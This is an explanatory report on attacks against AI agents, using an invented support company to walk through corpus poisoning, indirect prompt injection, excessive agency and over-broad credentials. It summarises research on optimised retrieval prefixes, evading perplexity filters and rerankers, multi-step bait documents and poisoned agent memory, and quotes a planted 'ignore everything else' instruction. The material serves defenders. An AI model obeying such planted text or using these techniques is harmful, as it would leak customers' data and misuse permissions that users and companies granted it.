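# How corpus poisoning, indirect prompt injection, excessive agency and supply-chain credentials combine in attacks on AI agents

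## How agents use retrieved documents, tools and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process paperwork. To do this work, an agent also needs documents to search, tools that act on other software, and credentials (keys, tokens, login sessions) that the other software accepts. An attacker who gets an agent to read a malicious document may be able to make it send out private data or alter a product, using permissions the attacker never held.

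The attacks covered in this report draw on four weaknesses. Corpus poisoning means planting an item in the corpus, the body of documents a system searches, so that the system retrieves it and behaves incorrectly as a result. Indirect prompt injection means that someone other than the agent's developer or user hides instructions in content the agent reads. Excessive agency is a design fault in which the agent has more tools, wider permissions or less human approval than its task requires. The fourth weakness is that agents often work with inherited credentials, which they can use only because the user, the host machine or a plugin already holds them. Some of these are supply-chain credentials, secrets that let the holder publish to, build or log in to systems that other people depend on.

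### One request from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented company, sells invoicing software to small businesses. Its support agent can search old support tickets and the product manuals, send email, and run diagnostic scripts on the build server, which compiles each new release and publishes it to customers. The agent has no account of its own. It uses the login of Dana, a support employee, for email and tickets, and a token belonging to the build server for scripts. Larkfield arrived at this arrangement by default, because Dana was already logged in when the agent went live and the scripts needed a machine to run on.

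A customer writes that her invoice export has been stopping halfway through since the March update. Dana pastes the message into the agent's window and asks the agent to find the cause and reply.

The agent begins with a search. Larkfield has already cut its tickets and manuals into short passages, or chunks, and put each chunk through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. The network's training gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The agent now does the same with the customer's problem and compares the result with every stored chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

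cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the document's. The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Dividing by their lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). An old ticket about stalled exports has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), a manual page on export formats has (0.8, 0, 0.6), and a page on changing passwords has (0, 0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so each score is the sum of the products of matching entries: 0.96 for the ticket, 0.64 for the formats page and 0 for the password page. In top-K retrieval, the system keeps the K chunks with the highest scores, so with K set to 2 it keeps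 the ticket and the formats page. An exact comparison with every chunk takes too long in a large corpus. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, describes the approximate nearest-neighbour search that systems use instead.

At this step the model comes to rely on the corpus. The score measures only how closely a chunk's subject matches the query, not who wrote the chunk or whether it is true, so the system retrieves a planted ticket that scores high enough just as it would a genuine one. Dehghantanha distinguishes outside content, such as web pages and emails, which designers should treat as hostile, from vetted collections behind access controls. The survey counts a private corpus's index among the components that the whole system's security depends on. Larkfield's tickets fall into both categories because strangers write them but only staff can open the private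 database that stores them.

The two chunks now join the model's context, which is all the text that the model reads at one step. The context also includes Larkfield's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, Dana's request and the customer's message. In the old ticket, a Larkfield engineer wrote that large exports fail in version 4.2, and said to check the customer's log with the export diagnostic and move the customer to 4.2.1 if the fault appears. The model therefore plans to run the diagnostic before writing the email.

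That is what Dana wants, but it also means the agent's plan now relies on text it has read. Dana never mentioned a diagnostic. The agent got the idea from a sentence in a retrieved document, and it was useful because it took that sentence as guidance. Larkfield would therefore need the model to tell good guidance from bad in text that may have come from anyone. Forbidding it to take direction from documents would make it a fairly poor support agent, since it could never act on what it read in a ticket.

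To run the diagnostic, the model writes a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and its input values, in this case the customer's account number. The model only writes the call. Ordinary software around it passes the call to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

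Larkfield's agent delegates diagnostics to a sub-agent, a second model loop with its own context and tools. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the general pattern as a central agent that hands out tasks to generic or specialised helpers so that the system can take on more work. At Larkfield, the main agent sends the sub-agent a message to run the export diagnostic on the account and report back. The sub-agent doesn't see the old ticket or Dana's request. Anything the main agent took from a document therefore reaches the sub-agent as part of an ordinary task from the main agent.

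The tool server checks the form of each call the agent makes, such as whether the tool exists and whether the account number is a number. If these checks pass, the server trusts the request and runs the script because the call came from a permitted agent. Dehghantanha argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before executing it. Larkfield's check is validation in a sense, but a harmful call can be as well-formed as a helpful one, and the server never receives the context that contains the reasons for the call.

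To read the customer's log, the script presents an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission from whoever sends it. Each token has a scope, the set of operations it allows. For instance, a token with a read-only scope for a mailbox can fetch messages but not send them. The sub-agent at Larkfield needs only to run one script and read one log, but the build server's token allows much more, including publishing new versions of the software, because the release engineers created it for their own automation.

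The log confirms the fault. The sub-agent reports this, the report joins the main agent's context, and the loop goes round again. This time the model calls the email tool, which uses Dana's login session, and the customer reads a polite message that tells her to install version 4.2.1. With the goal reached, the loop stops. (It would also have stopped if the agent had run out of its budget of steps or refused to go on.)

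In the last step, other systems accept the tool's requests based on its credentials. The mail server checks that the session is valid and sends the message, which the log shows as an email from Dana. The build server checks its own token in the same way. Both servers can establish whose credential was used and what it allows, but not whose idea the action was.

### Four weaknesses, two lists

Nothing went wrong that morning, but an attacker could get a different result without changing the system. Dehghantanha describes a harmful case in which a user asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular software project. Someone has added a line to the project's description file telling AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant has a tool for running commands and may well comply. Dehghantanha attributes the failure to the combination of trust in the retrieved text and a tool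 that executed commands unchecked.

The best-known catalogues of such risks come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose "Top 10" lists many developers use to set priorities. OWASP released the current edition of its general list for applications built on large language models in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). It published a separate list for agents in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025).

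The 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 security risks for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition, and OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describing it as "now number three". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists all ten. The other seven are, in order, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

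For the agent list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give the final names, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10. The four weaknesses have their nearest entries in these places:

| Weakness | Where trust passes | List for language-model applications (2026) | List for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | Corpus to model | Vector and embedding weaknesses (9); data and model poisoning (5) | Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
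| Indirect prompt injection | Text to plan | Prompt injection (1) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| Excessive agency | Plan to action | Excessive agency (3) | Tool Misuse (ASI02) |
| Inherited and supply-chain credentials | Tool to other systems | No entry of their own; partly under excessive agency (3) and supply chain (4) | Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03); Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |

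OWASP's categories fit credentials least well. Its supply chain entry for language-model applications, as SC Media summarises it, covers what comes into the application, such as third-party models, training data and adapters that may have been tampered with. Larkfield's build token creates the opposite problem, because it lets harm spread from the agent into software that Larkfield's customers install. The agent list comes closer. Under Identity & Privilege Abuse, Sotiropoulos describes a developer's assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. When tasks are handed over, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have had few privileges. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and it makes a private code repository public or deletes it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

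The entries are worth keeping apart because the weaknesses arise in different places, can be fixed by different people and last for different lengths of time. In Dehghantanha's classification, an injected prompt normally lasts for a session, while a poisoned document persists in the index, an over-broad token stays useful until someone revokes it, and a compromised supplier can keep coming back through the update channel. A team that found the bad ticket and closed the session would still need to revoke the token.

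Separate entries make prompt injection incidents harder to count, though. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the 2026 top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams already work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but some of the missing cases may also be in the databases under another label, since an attack that starts with a planted instruction and ends with a leaked customer file can easily be recorded as a leak.

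### A remedy for every entry

OWASP recommends mitigations for each risk, and its advice on excessive agency is especially concrete. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, names three root causes (too much functionality, too many permissions, too much autonomy) and gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant's plugin can also send mail, and a malicious message tricks the model into forwarding private information to an attacker. The developer could prevent this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, logging in to the mail account with a read-only scope, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. OWASP adds that logging and rate limits would not prevent the attack but could reduce the damage.

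Larkfield cannot copy all of this. Its agent answers customers, so it needs the tool for sending email. Dana could approve each message, but that would take up much of the time the agent saves her, and she would see the finished draft but probably not the old ticket that shaped it. OWASP also recommends that an agent act in the context of the specific user it serves, with the least privilege necessary. Larkfield's agent already works as Dana, but limiting its privileges is harder because her login gives it access to everything she can open.

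The advice for the other entries raises similar doubts. SC Media reports that OWASP tells developers to keep credentials out of the hidden text they give a model, such as its standing instructions. Larkfield already does this, but its build token is on the server, where the sub-agent's script can use it even though the model never reads it. Sotiropoulos recommends validating content before it enters an agent's memory or context, and tying tokens to a particular workflow. At Larkfield, this validation would have to let through honest engineers' notes that tell the reader to run a diagnostic. On injection itself, Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it most effective to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach, which leaves much of the problem to whoever sets the permissions.

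OWASP recognises that the risks overlap. Its excessive agency entry lists indirect prompt injection among the common triggers, and SC Media notes the same emphasis in the 2026 guidance. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 security and compliance frameworks. Larkfield could look up the recommended control for each weakness and assign it to a team. The ticket database team would screen tickets, the AI team would harden the model against injection, the support department would trim the tools, and the release engineers would look after the token. The system might still fail even if every weakness had a control and a team responsible for it.

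## How a poisoned document enters a corpus and gets retrieved

To reach Larkfield's agent through its documents, an attacker has to get a text into the corpus and then get the search to retrieve it from everything stored there when somebody makes an ordinary request. The first step is often easy because many companies let outsiders add to their corpora. Most of the research on corpus poisoning deals with the second step, which is harder.

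### Ways into the corpus

Anyone with a trial account can send Larkfield a support ticket. When staff close the ticket, it joins the engineers' notes in the searchable history. Outsiders can also add text to a corpus through contact forms, product reviews and public bug reports. Email is even easier, because the attacker only needs to know an address. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists email systems and online sources among the corpora that unverified people can write to.

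Shared drives are harder for a stranger to reach, but a contractor with edit rights to one folder could plant a file, or an employee might save a supplier's attachment there without reading it. Either file would then look like any other company document.

Agents that search the web read pages that anyone may have written. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades attackers by what they can change. Some can only publish their own pages. Others can edit existing pages, such as forum threads and encyclopedia entries, or insert entries into the search results through advertising or a compromised search tool. Editing works well because an established page already ranks highly. The paper describes an experiment in which the attacker rewrote about 13 words on one popular page of user-written content. Research agents then retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of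 runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. None of the 34 studies in the paper's core review covers an attacker who controls the search service itself.

The agent can also add to the corpus. Larkfield stores each reply with the ticket it answers, so later searches may return text that the agent wrote. If a planted ticket has shaped one reply, the corpus then holds a second copy of the attacker's claim, under Dana's name. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that deliberately turns the system's biased answers into new documents and adds them to the corpus.

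### The retrieval condition

Under top-K retrieval, a planted item p reaches the model for a query q if

sim(q, p) > sim(q, d) for all but at most K − 1 of the clean items d.

To be retrieved, the planted item has to beat the K-th best clean score, because K clean items with higher scores would fill all K places. Chang and colleagues write that "at most K" clean items can score higher, but the limit is K − 1.

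Suppose Larkfield's corpus has five items, and their scores for the query about stalled exports are 0.96 (the old ticket), 0.64 (the page on export formats), 0.51 (a page on printing invoices), 0.22 (a page on tax rates) and 0 (the page on passwords). With K set to 2, a planted ticket has to score above 0.64 to be retrieved. A ticket that consists only of instructions to the agent might score 0 and not be retrieved. A planted ticket that scored 0.71 would rank second, behind the old ticket, and the model would receive it instead of the useful page on export formats.

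Adding ten thousand pages about passwords would not change this result, but one more good ticket about stalled exports, with a score of 0.90, would raise the score needed for retrieval from 0.64 to 0.90 and keep the planted ticket out.

The best-known early attack built around this condition is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents.) Each planted text has one part that gets it retrieved and another that contains a false answer for the model to repeat. When the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is a copy of the target question. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports that the attack succeeds 90% of the time on standard question-answering tests.

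### Eleven corpora and one planted item per query

PoisonedRAG plants false facts. Chang and colleagues studied planted instructions and investigated whether an ordinary search would ever retrieve them. They point out that earlier experiments typically skipped the search and placed the malicious text in the model's context, for instance by making it the latest email and having the user ask about the latest email.

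They drew 100 queries from each of 11 public test corpora. For every query, they planted a single text that told the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether the text appeared among the top five results. They tried the text on its own, with the query copied in front of it, and with an optimised prefix, a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a program had picked to raise the similarity score. They used the same open embedding model, with 139 million parameters, for all 11 corpora.

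On its own, the text never reached the top five in any corpus. Copying the query helped in some corpora but brought the rate to only about 20% on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. The optimised prefix did far better, as these percentages of queries show:

| Corpus | Contents | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 7.9 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| TREC-COVID | Biomedical papers | 0.4 | 7.6 | 87.6 |
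| NFCorpus | Biomedical texts | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Natural Questions | Question answering | 7.0 | 48.8 | 98.6 |
| HotpotQA | Question answering | 11.4 | 80.4 | 100 |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 31.6 | 73.4 | 97.8 |
| ArguAna | Arguments | 1.8 | 16.6 | 77.5 |
| DBPedia | Descriptions of entities | 45.8 | 91.4 | 100 |
| SCIDOCS | Scientific papers | 24.0 | 78.2 | 100 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 10.2 | 62.4 | 99.8 |
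| SciFact | Checking scientific claims | 77.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Average | | 28.4 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

Chang and colleagues describe this as near-100% retrieval, which fits most results in the table but not those for MS MARCO or ArguAna. The MS MARCO rate also varied between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. On these two harder corpora, prefixes of around 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%.

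They then compared eight embedding models on the financial corpus alone. The set included small open models, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and commercial services from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. A prefix made for the model being tested nearly always worked. Making one cost about $0.21 per target query with the OpenAI or Voyage service and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. For the open models they timed, it took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on one graphics processor. They didn't run all eight models on all 11 corpora, so the result is weaker evidence about embedding models in general than their word "universal" suggests. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which tested 10 or 50 planted documents in corpora of millions, reports large differences between retrievers and between datasets.

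Agents complicate this because they often reword a request before searching. Chang and colleagues tested the effect on a mailbox from the Enron email archive, with one planted email per question. In one task, copying the user's question into the email got it into the top five results only 56% of the time. With the ten-token prefix, the email reached the top five at least 98% of the time in every task. Once retrieved, these emails caused agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to take harmful actions.

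An attacker may not need to know the exact question a user will ask. *TROPT* (2026) describes a test with ten planted passages among 8 million. The researchers optimised the passages on 61 questions about Harry Potter and evaluated them on 62 other Harry Potter questions. The attack succeeded 72% to 76% of the time on the two embedding models tested.

### Why a few tokens are enough

Many embedding models produce a vector for each token and then pool these vectors, for example by averaging, into one vector for the whole text. Tokens whose vectors point strongly towards the query can therefore pull the whole text's vector towards it. Larkfield's query vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and an instruction with the vector (0, 0, 1) scores 0 against it. If a prefix adds (0.8, 0.6, 0), the sum is (0.8, 0.6, 1), which has length √2, and the score rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The planted ticket now ranks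 above the page on export formats, even though most of the ticket's words have nothing to do with exports.

If the embedding were a plain average of token vectors, ten tokens out of a hundred would have little effect on it, so the attacker needs tokens with an unusually large effect. Chang and colleagues find them by guided trial and error, without access to the model's internals. Their program draws random strings, has the embedding service compute the vector for each string joined to the attack text, keeps the strings that score best, and favours their tokens in the next round.

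They also prove that this works quickly in a simplified case. If every position contributed separately to the score, so that

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

the number of rounds needed to get close to the best prefix would grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Trying every string of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V would take Vⁿ attempts. Real embedding models don't add up so neatly, and for them the evidence is the experiments rather than the theorem.

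A finished prefix tends to be a jumble of words related to the query, and it can be reused. When Chang and colleagues put a prefix made for one attack text in front of others, the similarity rose in every case, from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. So an attacker could change the instruction without making a new prefix.

Competition from relevant clean documents explains where the prefix failed better than corpus size does. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of queries in FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, but on only 77.5% in ArguAna, which has fewer than 100,000. Chang and colleagues measure this competition by the score of the fifth-best clean document for each query. In NFCorpus, where the attack never failed, this score averaged about 0.64. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed. Larkfield's agent is therefore most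 exposed on questions that its own documents answer badly, and an attacker who has used the product's help pages could probably guess which ones.

Prefixes transfer less well between embedding models. On the financial corpus, those made with one Qwen model generally worked on the rest of the family, but a prefix made with the smallest Qwen3 model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Prefixes made with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models. Thornton saw a similar gap in a small case study of 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted texts optimised for other corpora never succeeded there, but texts optimised with the vendor system's own embedding model always ranked first or second. Keeping the embedding model secret may therefore help a little, although attackers have only a limited number of popular models to guess from.

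A prefix's position in the text also matters for some models. Moving a prefix from the start to the twentieth token cut its success on OpenAI's model from 80% to nearly zero. Most of the other models were much less sensitive to position, and several still retrieved the text more than 80% of the time after Chang and colleagues scattered the prefix's tokens through it at random.

### Paraphrasing, perplexity filters and masking

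Chang and colleagues tested three defences that leave the search method unchanged. The simplest paraphrases the user's query before searching, in case the prefix works only for one wording. In most corpora this lowered the poisoned document's retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points. The largest drop was on TREC-COVID, to around 44%. When the attacker prepared for the defence by optimising against several paraphrases at once, the rate recovered. On MS MARCO it reached 79.1%, compared with 69.8% in the same experiment with no defence.

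Perplexity filters flag unnatural text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, so it is low for fluent prose and high for jumbled words. Using GPT-2, a model from 2019, Chang and colleagues found an average perplexity of 46.6 for clean financial documents and 154.1 for planted ones. A filter could separate many of these, but repeating the planted text once within the document lowered the planted average to 14.4, because a model predicts repeated words easily. This defeats a filter that rejects only high values, but a filter for duplicated passages might well catch it, so the result doesn't fully support their conclusion that perplexity filtering is "fundamentally flawed".

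Other attackers avoid jumbled text. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) notes that PoisonedRAG and some similar methods produce high-perplexity text that simple filters can catch, and that newer work aims for fluent text. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write their planted passages in an encyclopedic style. Average perplexity on Natural Questions was 55.45 for the planted passages and 31.71 for clean ones, but the ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would have missed many planted passages or removed many clean ones.

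Masking replaces some of a document's tokens with blanks to try to remove the prefix. Blanking ten tokens at random left retrieval at 100% on the financial corpus. Blanking exactly the prefix tokens reduced it noticeably, but a defender doesn't know which tokens those are, and many are ordinary words such as "business", the most frequent token in the financial prefixes.

### Keyword search, chunking and reranking

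Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only search by embedding similarity, without keyword search or reranking. This is an important limit because many companies use both. Other researchers have since measured how much each helps.

Hybrid search combines the embedding score with a keyword score, which is higher when a document contains the query's own words, especially rare ones. Thornton scales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and mixes them:

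score = α · (vector score) + (1 − α) · (keyword score)

Thornton's attack needs the search to return two planted documents together. On 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, vector search alone returned both in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). Hybrid search returned both in none of the 50 attacks with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When Thornton optimised the documents for both scores at once, between 20% and 44% of attacks succeeded, though this test used a sample of 2,000 documents.

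On a 2,000-document sample from FEVER, hybrid search still returned both planted documents in all 25 trials. Thornton counts these trials as failed attacks because the documents also appeared for nearly all harmless queries, which someone would presumably notice. That is generous to hybrid search, since an agent that reads the planted text on every request could do a lot of damage before anyone notices. It is also unclear how well hybrid search would block Chang and colleagues' single planted item, but one of their variants includes the user's question as well as the prefix and would probably score well on keywords.

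Reranking adds a second model that reads the query together with each candidate and scores the pair again. This is slower than comparing stored vectors, so systems rerank only the candidates found by the first search. Yang and colleagues retrieved 100 passages in the first search and kept five after reranking. They also added the target question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted passage gained no advantage by copying it. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, the reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. For planted passages that openly instructed the model to give a certain answer, the success rate fell from 67.2% to 2.4%.

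Then they built an attack for rerankers. Its passages state the false answer directly and stay on the subject, and a program changes about 1% of the characters to raise the score the reranker gives them. Success went back up to 72.2%, or 58.6% with one planted passage. The program needs access to the parameters of the reranker or a similar model, but the passages reached 63.0% even without the character changes. These figures come from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They concern false answers, so they don't show that an open instruction could get past the reranker equally well.

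Chunking causes older attacks a different problem. An attacker may optimise a whole document, but the system searches pieces of it. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measure the loss by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the query by the similarity of the whole document:

signal retention = max over chunks c of sim(q, c) / sim(q, D)

A retention of 1 means that some chunk matches the query as well as the full document D. With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG's median retention was 0.319, below the 0.70 that a chunk needed to survive reranking reliably. Across six language models released between 2023 and 2025, chunking and reranking together reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 84–93% to 12–17%. Nie and colleagues then wrote documents in which each passage makes sense alone and answers the question, and optimised them for many chunk boundaries.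 Median retention rose to 0.807 at the same chunk size, and the attack succeeded 89–96% of the time in the main test.

*Confundo* (2026) also points out that real systems don't index documents word for word, and reports that even slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. Ordinary processing therefore gives real protection against attackers who haven't planned for it. Larkfield could add keyword search and a reranker at modest cost, and both might also improve its answers. But experiments so far suggest that an attacker who knows the usual setup can regain much of the effectiveness these measures remove.

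### Agents that search more than once

An agent can also search again after reading what it finds, which makes a single false document less effective. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG on agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. The tests covered two agent designs, four open models from 2024 and 2025, and three sets of questions that require several facts. PoisonedRAG made the agents give the attacker's answer in 0% to 10% of cases. In the paper's examples, an agent identified a conflict between a planted document and the question, then searched for something else.

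One attack uses several documents in sequence. The first is a bait document written to match a search the agent is likely to make. It claims that a term in the question is invalid and recommends searching for an invented phrase instead. That search retrieves documents that recommend further searches, and the last document supplies the attacker's answer. The attack succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases.

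The retrieval condition helps explain why, because only the bait has to compete with clean documents. No clean document contains the invented phrase, so the K-th best clean score for the new query is very low, and the remaining planted documents need no optimisation. The attack worked well only when the agents made the searches themselves. When Choi and colleagues put all the same content into one document, success fell from 39% to 12% for one agent and from 51% to 6% for another.

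Hiding the agent's reasoning and search queries from the attacker helped somewhat, but the attack still worked 23% to 38% of the time. A filter on retrieved documents cut the success rate to 10% or less for one agent design on one question set, but the other design still gave the attacker's answer in at least 40% of cases. Choi and colleagues assume that the search engine has already indexed the planted pages, which isn't guaranteed for a new website. They also didn't test closed commercial models, and a stronger model might be fooled less often.

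*FORGE* (2026) also reports that early reading shapes later searches, since one planted document can steer a research agent's plan and bring more poisoned evidence into later rounds. Luo and colleagues planted pages that contained no instructions, only an invented measure for comparing products. In 3,520 test runs, research agents adopted the measure often enough that the attacker's product was the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. Planted instructions had almost no effect under the same budget.

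### Waiting for a query, or loaded every time

A poisoned document in an index has no effect until a query retrieves it, which may take months. An attacker can also deliberately limit which queries retrieve it. Tran and colleagues describe attacks, including AgentPoison, in which the search returns the planted text only if the query contains a particular trigger phrase. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a success rate above 80% for AgentPoison with less than 0.1% of the corpus poisoned. Routine testing is unlikely to find such a document because ordinary queries don't retrieve it. Thornton suggests checking the search logs for documents that appear almost exclusively in response to sensitive queries. That could work, but someone has to decide which queries are sensitive, and the logs can only reveal documents that have already been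 retrieved.

An agent's memory can be poisoned in the same way if the agent searches it like any other corpus. AgentPoison targets this kind of long-term memory as well as document collections. But some agents also keep a short file of notes, such as a user's preferences or lessons from earlier tasks, and the software loads the whole file into the context at the start of each session. A malicious note in that file doesn't need to be similar to any query, so prefixes, rerankers and competing documents don't affect whether it reaches the model.

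The agent is much more exposed to a note in the file that loads every time than to a planted ticket. Suppose 1% of Larkfield's sessions involve a question that suits the ticket, and the search returns the ticket in 94% of those. The chance that the agent reads it in any one session is 0.01 × 0.94, or 0.94%. Over 100 independent sessions, the chance that it reads the ticket at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0094)¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The note would be in the context in all 100.

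A poisoned document can also lead to a poisoned note. The agent might retrieve the planted ticket once, mistake its advice for a useful lesson and save it to the notes file. If Larkfield later found the ticket and deleted it from the index, the agent would still read the note, and nothing would connect the note to the ticket unless the software recorded where each note came from.

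## How retrieved text comes to act as an instruction

Suppose the search returns both the planted ticket and the engineer's old note, and Larkfield's agent reads them together. In the note, the engineer says to run the export diagnostic. The planted ticket describes a similar fault and adds that whoever handles the case should email the customer's invoice history to an outside address. Dana would want the agent to follow the note and ignore the ticket, but both texts came from the same database and both contain instructions.

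Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that a stranger could instead leave instructions on a web page for a system such as Microsoft's Bing Chat to read, and argued that such systems blur the line between data and instructions. Attackers now use the technique on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, and Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

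### One sequence of tokens

The model receives its whole context as one long sequence of tokens. From this sequence it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model writes both its replies and its tool calls this way. The formula has no separate input for instructions, so sentences from Larkfield and from a stranger enter it in the same form, and either can make a particular tool call more likely.

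Developers use special tokens to mark where the standing instructions end and where a user's message or a tool's output begins. But the model processes these markers as tokens too, and it learns how much they matter only through training. An operating system can stop a program from writing to protected memory whatever the program contains, but nothing comparable stops a retrieved sentence from affecting the model's next token. The model has learned to give Larkfield's instructions priority over the ticket, but it may not always do so.

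Planted text also gets more than one chance to work. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context at step t as

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where s is the standing instructions, u the user's request, and the a's and o's are the agent's earlier actions and what it read after each one. If o₁ contains the planted ticket, so does every later context. An agent that ignores the ticket at step 2 reads it again at steps 3 and 4.

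Damianakis and Psounis summarise how several vendors say their models should rank the sources in a context. The company that trained the model comes first, then the platform, the application's developer and the user. Retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, uploaded files and text that a user quotes have no authority. The customer's message therefore has none, even though Dana pasted it into her request. This ranking is sensible, but models don't necessarily follow it.

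### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose Larkfield's website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name. If an attacker includes SQL in the name, the database will run it. This is SQL injection, and it seems to exploit the same mistake as prompt injection, since in both cases a developer joins trusted instructions to a stranger's text and passes the result to a machine that acts on it.

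Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the user's input, such as a name. The database parses the query and treats whatever fills the placeholder as a plain value, so it never interprets an attacker's input as a command.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, warns developers not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025), David C calls the comparison dangerous. A database handles instructions and data differently, so software can keep them separate, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C argues that training models to favour instructions, marking data and detecting injections all try to impose this separation on a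 technology that lacks it.

David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. David C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL, which developers built into many websites before protecting them. Attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

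The argument concerns current models, and it doesn't show that injections must succeed often. Training could make a model very reluctant to obey a retrieved document. But developers can only test that reluctance on examples, whereas a parameterised query also protects against inputs nobody has thought of. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible injections of 50 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test them all.

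### Training a model to rank its sources

One way to train this reluctance starts with a task that the model completes correctly when its documents are clean. The developer inserts an injection into one document and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it still takes the original actions. In He and colleagues' notation, the training reduces

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ)

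where aₜ is the action the model took with clean documents, H′ₜ is the context with the injection in it, and π is the probability the model gives to that action. The total is small when the correct actions remain likely despite the injection. Larkfield's model would practise running the diagnostic and answering the customer with the planted ticket in view.

Another method, reinforcement learning, lets the model act and then scores the result:

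reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the model finishes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. A model that refuses gets no reward, which matters because refusing would let the customer down. A model can decline a user's harmful request entirely, but an agent that finds an injection in a ticket still has to use the rest of the ticket.

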